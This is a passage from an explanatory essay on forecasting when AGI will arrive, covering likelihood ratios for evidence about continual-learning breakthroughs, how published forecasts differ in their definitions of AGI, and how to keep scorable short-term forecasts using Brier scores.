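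Silence is also evidence, though weaker than people tend to think. In the example, a laboratory with a breakthrough stays quiet 40% of the time and one without stays quiet 80% of the time. A year of silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one half, which lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to about 5% but doesn't rule one out. A reader who raises the forecast after an announcement has to lower it a little when none comes, or the forecast can only go up.

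A confident tone strongly influences people, but it should barely change a forecast. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often speakers sound certain when they are right than when they are wrong. If 80% of executives with a real breakthrough sound certain, and so do 70% of those without one, the ratio is 1.14, which raises a 25% estimate that the claim is true to 28%. The estimate should be lower for a speaker who has been equally certain before and turned out wrong.

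### Which evidence deserves the largest ratio

Evidence is strong when it would be hard to produce if the claim were false. That depends on who chose the test, how many chances there were for a lucky result, and whether anyone outside the company could have found a problem. The ratios in this table are rough guesses for a claim about weight-level learning:

| Evidence | Rough ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
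| Executive's remark | 1 to 1.5 | Costs nothing, and the speaker might say it anyway |
| Press release or demonstration | 1.5 to 3 | Something exists, but the company chose what to show |
| Technical paper by the inventors | 3 to 6 | Others can look for mistakes, though the inventors chose the tests |
| Outside test of the company's system | 5 to 15 | The company can't choose the questions, but the tester may not see how the system works |
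| Independent replication | 10 to 30 | The method works for people who could have reported failure |
| Working product, tested by outsiders for months | 30 or more | Many users, changing tasks and plenty of time for problems to appear |

Demis Hassabis's October forecast that AGI is two to three years away belongs in the top row. He has seen unreleased work, so the remark is some evidence, but he hasn't announced a solution to continual learning. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to about 12% and the AGI forecast by 0.3 of a percentage point. The remark is also about AGI in general, so a reader who trusts his judgement might change the other numbers as well.

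A replication may be stronger evidence about the method than a product is, but even an exact replication of a small experiment doesn't show whether the method works in a leading model. A product shows that something works at full scale and at an affordable cost. The ratio in the bottom row applies to it only if its apparent learning doesn't come from saved notes.

Nobody should multiply all six ratios together, because a chief executive's remark, the press release and the company's paper often rest on one experiment, and a mistake in that experiment would undermine all three. When they do, it is best to use the ratio for the strongest item and add very little for the rest.

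### What the current forecasts are forecasting

The example began with an invented 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Published forecasts are an obvious place to look for a better number, but their dates range from 2027 to the end of the century:

| Source | Median date | What has to exist | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Mid-2028 | AI that a leading laboratory would keep in preference to its human programmers | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
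| Metaculus (July 2026) | October 2032 | One system that passes several set tests, including a long conversation and a robotics task | None |
| AI Impacts survey (answers from December 2024) | 2042 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | 2047 | AI that beats top professionals at desk work, at limited cost | AGI arrives before 2100 |
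| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | 2050 | As above | As above |
| AI Impacts survey, second question | 2098 | Automation of every occupation | Science continues without major disruption |

The two AI Impacts rows show how much the wording matters. Both come from the same survey, the 2024 round of a series AI Impacts has run since 2016, described in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The date for machines being able to do every job is 56 years later than the date for their doing every task better and more cheaply than people, even though the ability to do every task would seem to imply the ability to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand why, though the definitions and the phrasing of the questions probably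 contribute. Picturing a surgeon or a priest seems to make people more cautious than picturing a list of tasks.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received replies to about 10% of them. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Its answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026. The median for the task question had already moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023, so a survey taken today might well give an earlier date than 2042.

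The Forecasting Research Institute's date depends on a condition that headlines tend to drop. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the condition, these become

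by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

so the date at which the overall chance reaches 50% is in the late 2050s, not 2050. This is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The panel is also forecasting its own future opinion, and its members might take a while to agree that AGI had arrived.

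The median doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An announcement that contradicts the median may therefore agree with many of the experts.

The Metaculus question is easier in some ways and harder in others. Manifold's prediction-market copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes the main rule, that one unified system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car when given a suitable robot body, and do well on two older tests of knowledge and programming. The question doesn't limit the system's cost or require it to beat professionals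 in every occupation. The community's median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 in August 2025. It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus' own list of questions. The date hardly changed during a year of rapid progress in software, perhaps partly because such progress isn't enough to meet the model car requirement.

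Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is for an automated coder, not for AGI, which AI Futures Project defines as a later milestone, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he brought the date forward from late 2029. In its next update, AI Futures Project said that its forecasts had become slightly shorter again and clarified that they assume only technical limits slow progress. Someone who expects governments or companies to impose long pauses should choose a later date, even if they agree with the rest of the forecast.

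The newer update also contains a simple model that a reader can check by hand. It uses uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. Kokotajlo puts this at 2 now, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

months = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

That takes us from July 2026 to spring 2028. But the present uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or spring 2029. The team's two other methods, based on revenue and on METR's time horizon, gave similar dates to the uplift method. That agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three.

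Definitions explain only part of the gap. The median expert and Kokotajlo disagree about the speed of progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. An AI that could do this would still fall well short of replacing a laboratory's programmers, so the median expert expects an easier milestone about two years after Kokotajlo expects a harder one.

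The evidence favours the faster forecast. In May, towards the end of the survey, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. METR's 50% horizon has doubled roughly every four and a half months since GPT-4. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours within about six months, not four years. The trend could break, so 2028 is still possible. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But 18 months of mostly technical progress is a weak test of a forecast for 2050.

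### Where learning enters these forecasts

None of the definitions in the table explicitly requires a system to learn from experience and remember it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* points out that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities might still meet the Metaculus criteria. Frozen models with notes could also meet the definition of the automated coder, if they turn out to program well enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition may require learning indirectly, because a system would have to do most of the desk work in every occupation, including the parts that depend on knowing a particular client or firm.

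In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts what share of its panel would call each of several weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030. The median answer was 20% for long-term memory and 55% for metacognition, which covers knowing what one doesn't know and guiding one's own learning. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that most respondents thought memory could be solved with databases and longer contexts, while many called metacognition and continual learning the core unsolved limitation. The experts thus expected products to remember facts before they could teach themselves a job, which fits what has happened since. But they disagreed widely about metacognition, with the middle half of answers running from 30% to 70%.

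AI Futures Project doesn't model continual learning separately in the methods it describes. If AI's poor learning keeps programmers from handing over their work, uplift should grow more slowly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, also moves his dates later to allow for unknown limitations and a shortage of training data. This approach is sensible for forecasting coding but less convincing for jobs that leave few written records.

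Two essays that start from the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about whether its arrival can be forecast. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* forecasts each missing ability separately and counts continual learning among the hardest that remain, but considers it solvable. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that its absence makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict, because long-term memory storage has shown no measurable progress. Nobody can extrapolate from a series of zero scores, which is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but a forecast is still possible. The reader in the worked example didn't know when a breakthrough would come either, and still reached 27% by estimating how likely one was and how much it would matter.

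Even people who name similar dates may mean different things. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes what Hassabis calls the Einstein Test, in which a developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity. Very few humans would pass, but a frozen model might, because the test doesn't require it to remember anything afterwards. In January 2025 Dario Amodei also said two to three years, but for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". His range starts in January 2027, almost two years before Hassabis's.

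The State of AI Report's latest edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this leaves nothing to grade the prediction against next autumn, although the report grades its other forecasts quite strictly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is especially reliable and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. A reader can therefore take a starting number from the source with the closest definition, adjust it for the condition attached, and keep the range wide.

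### Keeping a forecast that can be scored

A forecast for 2030 gives no feedback until 2030. Smaller questions with earlier deadlines show sooner whether a forecaster is going wrong. A reader interested in weight-level learning could start 2027 with these, again with invented probabilities:

| Question | Deadline | Probability | What a yes would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a group with no tie to the inventors report that a model with at least 100 billion weights learned 200 lessons in a row in its weights, could use 80% of them afterwards, and lost no more than two points on general tests? | 31 December 2027 | 14% | Breakthrough: up, with a ratio of 20 |
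| Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google document a general assistant that updates its weights from a customer's ordinary use? | 31 December 2027 | 10% | Breakthrough: up, with a ratio of 3 until outsiders test it |
| Will an outside tester find that such a product still uses lessons six months later, with all saved text cleared and its old skills intact? | 31 December 2028 | 12% | Breakthrough: up, with a ratio of 30 |
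| Will a published trial find that a frozen model with notes matches employees of six months' standing in a job with few written records? | 31 December 2028 | 20% | Chance that AGI requires such learning: from 60% to 30% |

The 14% follows from the earlier example. After the announcement, the breakthrough had a 25% chance of being real. A real one had a 50% chance of passing the outside test and a false one 2.5%:

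0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.025 = 0.144

If a forecaster's answer to a small question conflicts with what the large forecast implies, one of the two is wrong, and it is much better to notice this before the deadline. The first and third questions each have several conditions. The State of AI Report grades such forecasts on every condition, not just the easiest, and a private forecaster should do the same.

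The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, then grades the answers. Suppose the first three end in no and the fourth in yes:

(0.14² + 0.10² + 0.12² + 0.80²) / 4 = (0.020 + 0.010 + 0.014 + 0.640) / 4 = 0.17

Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, and so would answering 0% to every question. The forecaster did better than both but was clearly too doubtful about notes. Four questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, so it helps to add a few every year.

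People often change a forecast just before the deadline and remember only the last number. Averaging the score over the whole period limits how much a late change can improve it. If the fourth forecast was 20% for 23 months and 90% for the last month, and the event happened, its score would be (23 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.01) / 24, or 0.61, hardly better than the 0.64 for leaving it at 20%.

The forecaster should also write down in advance how the forecast would change if the answer is no, because it is easy to ignore a deadline that passes without news. If nobody reports a qualifying replication by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.975, or about 0.51. The probability that the announced breakthrough is real falls from 25% to 15%, and the AGI forecast falls from 29% to 28%.

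The passing of time matters more than that. The forecast included a 45% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if AGI doesn't require such learning. If the yearly chance is constant over the four years, a year without AGI reduces that 45% to 1 − 0.55^(3/4), or 36%, and lowers the overall forecast by nearly four points. A reader who still says 29% at the end of 2027, after a year with no AGI and no relevant news, has in effect become more optimistic.
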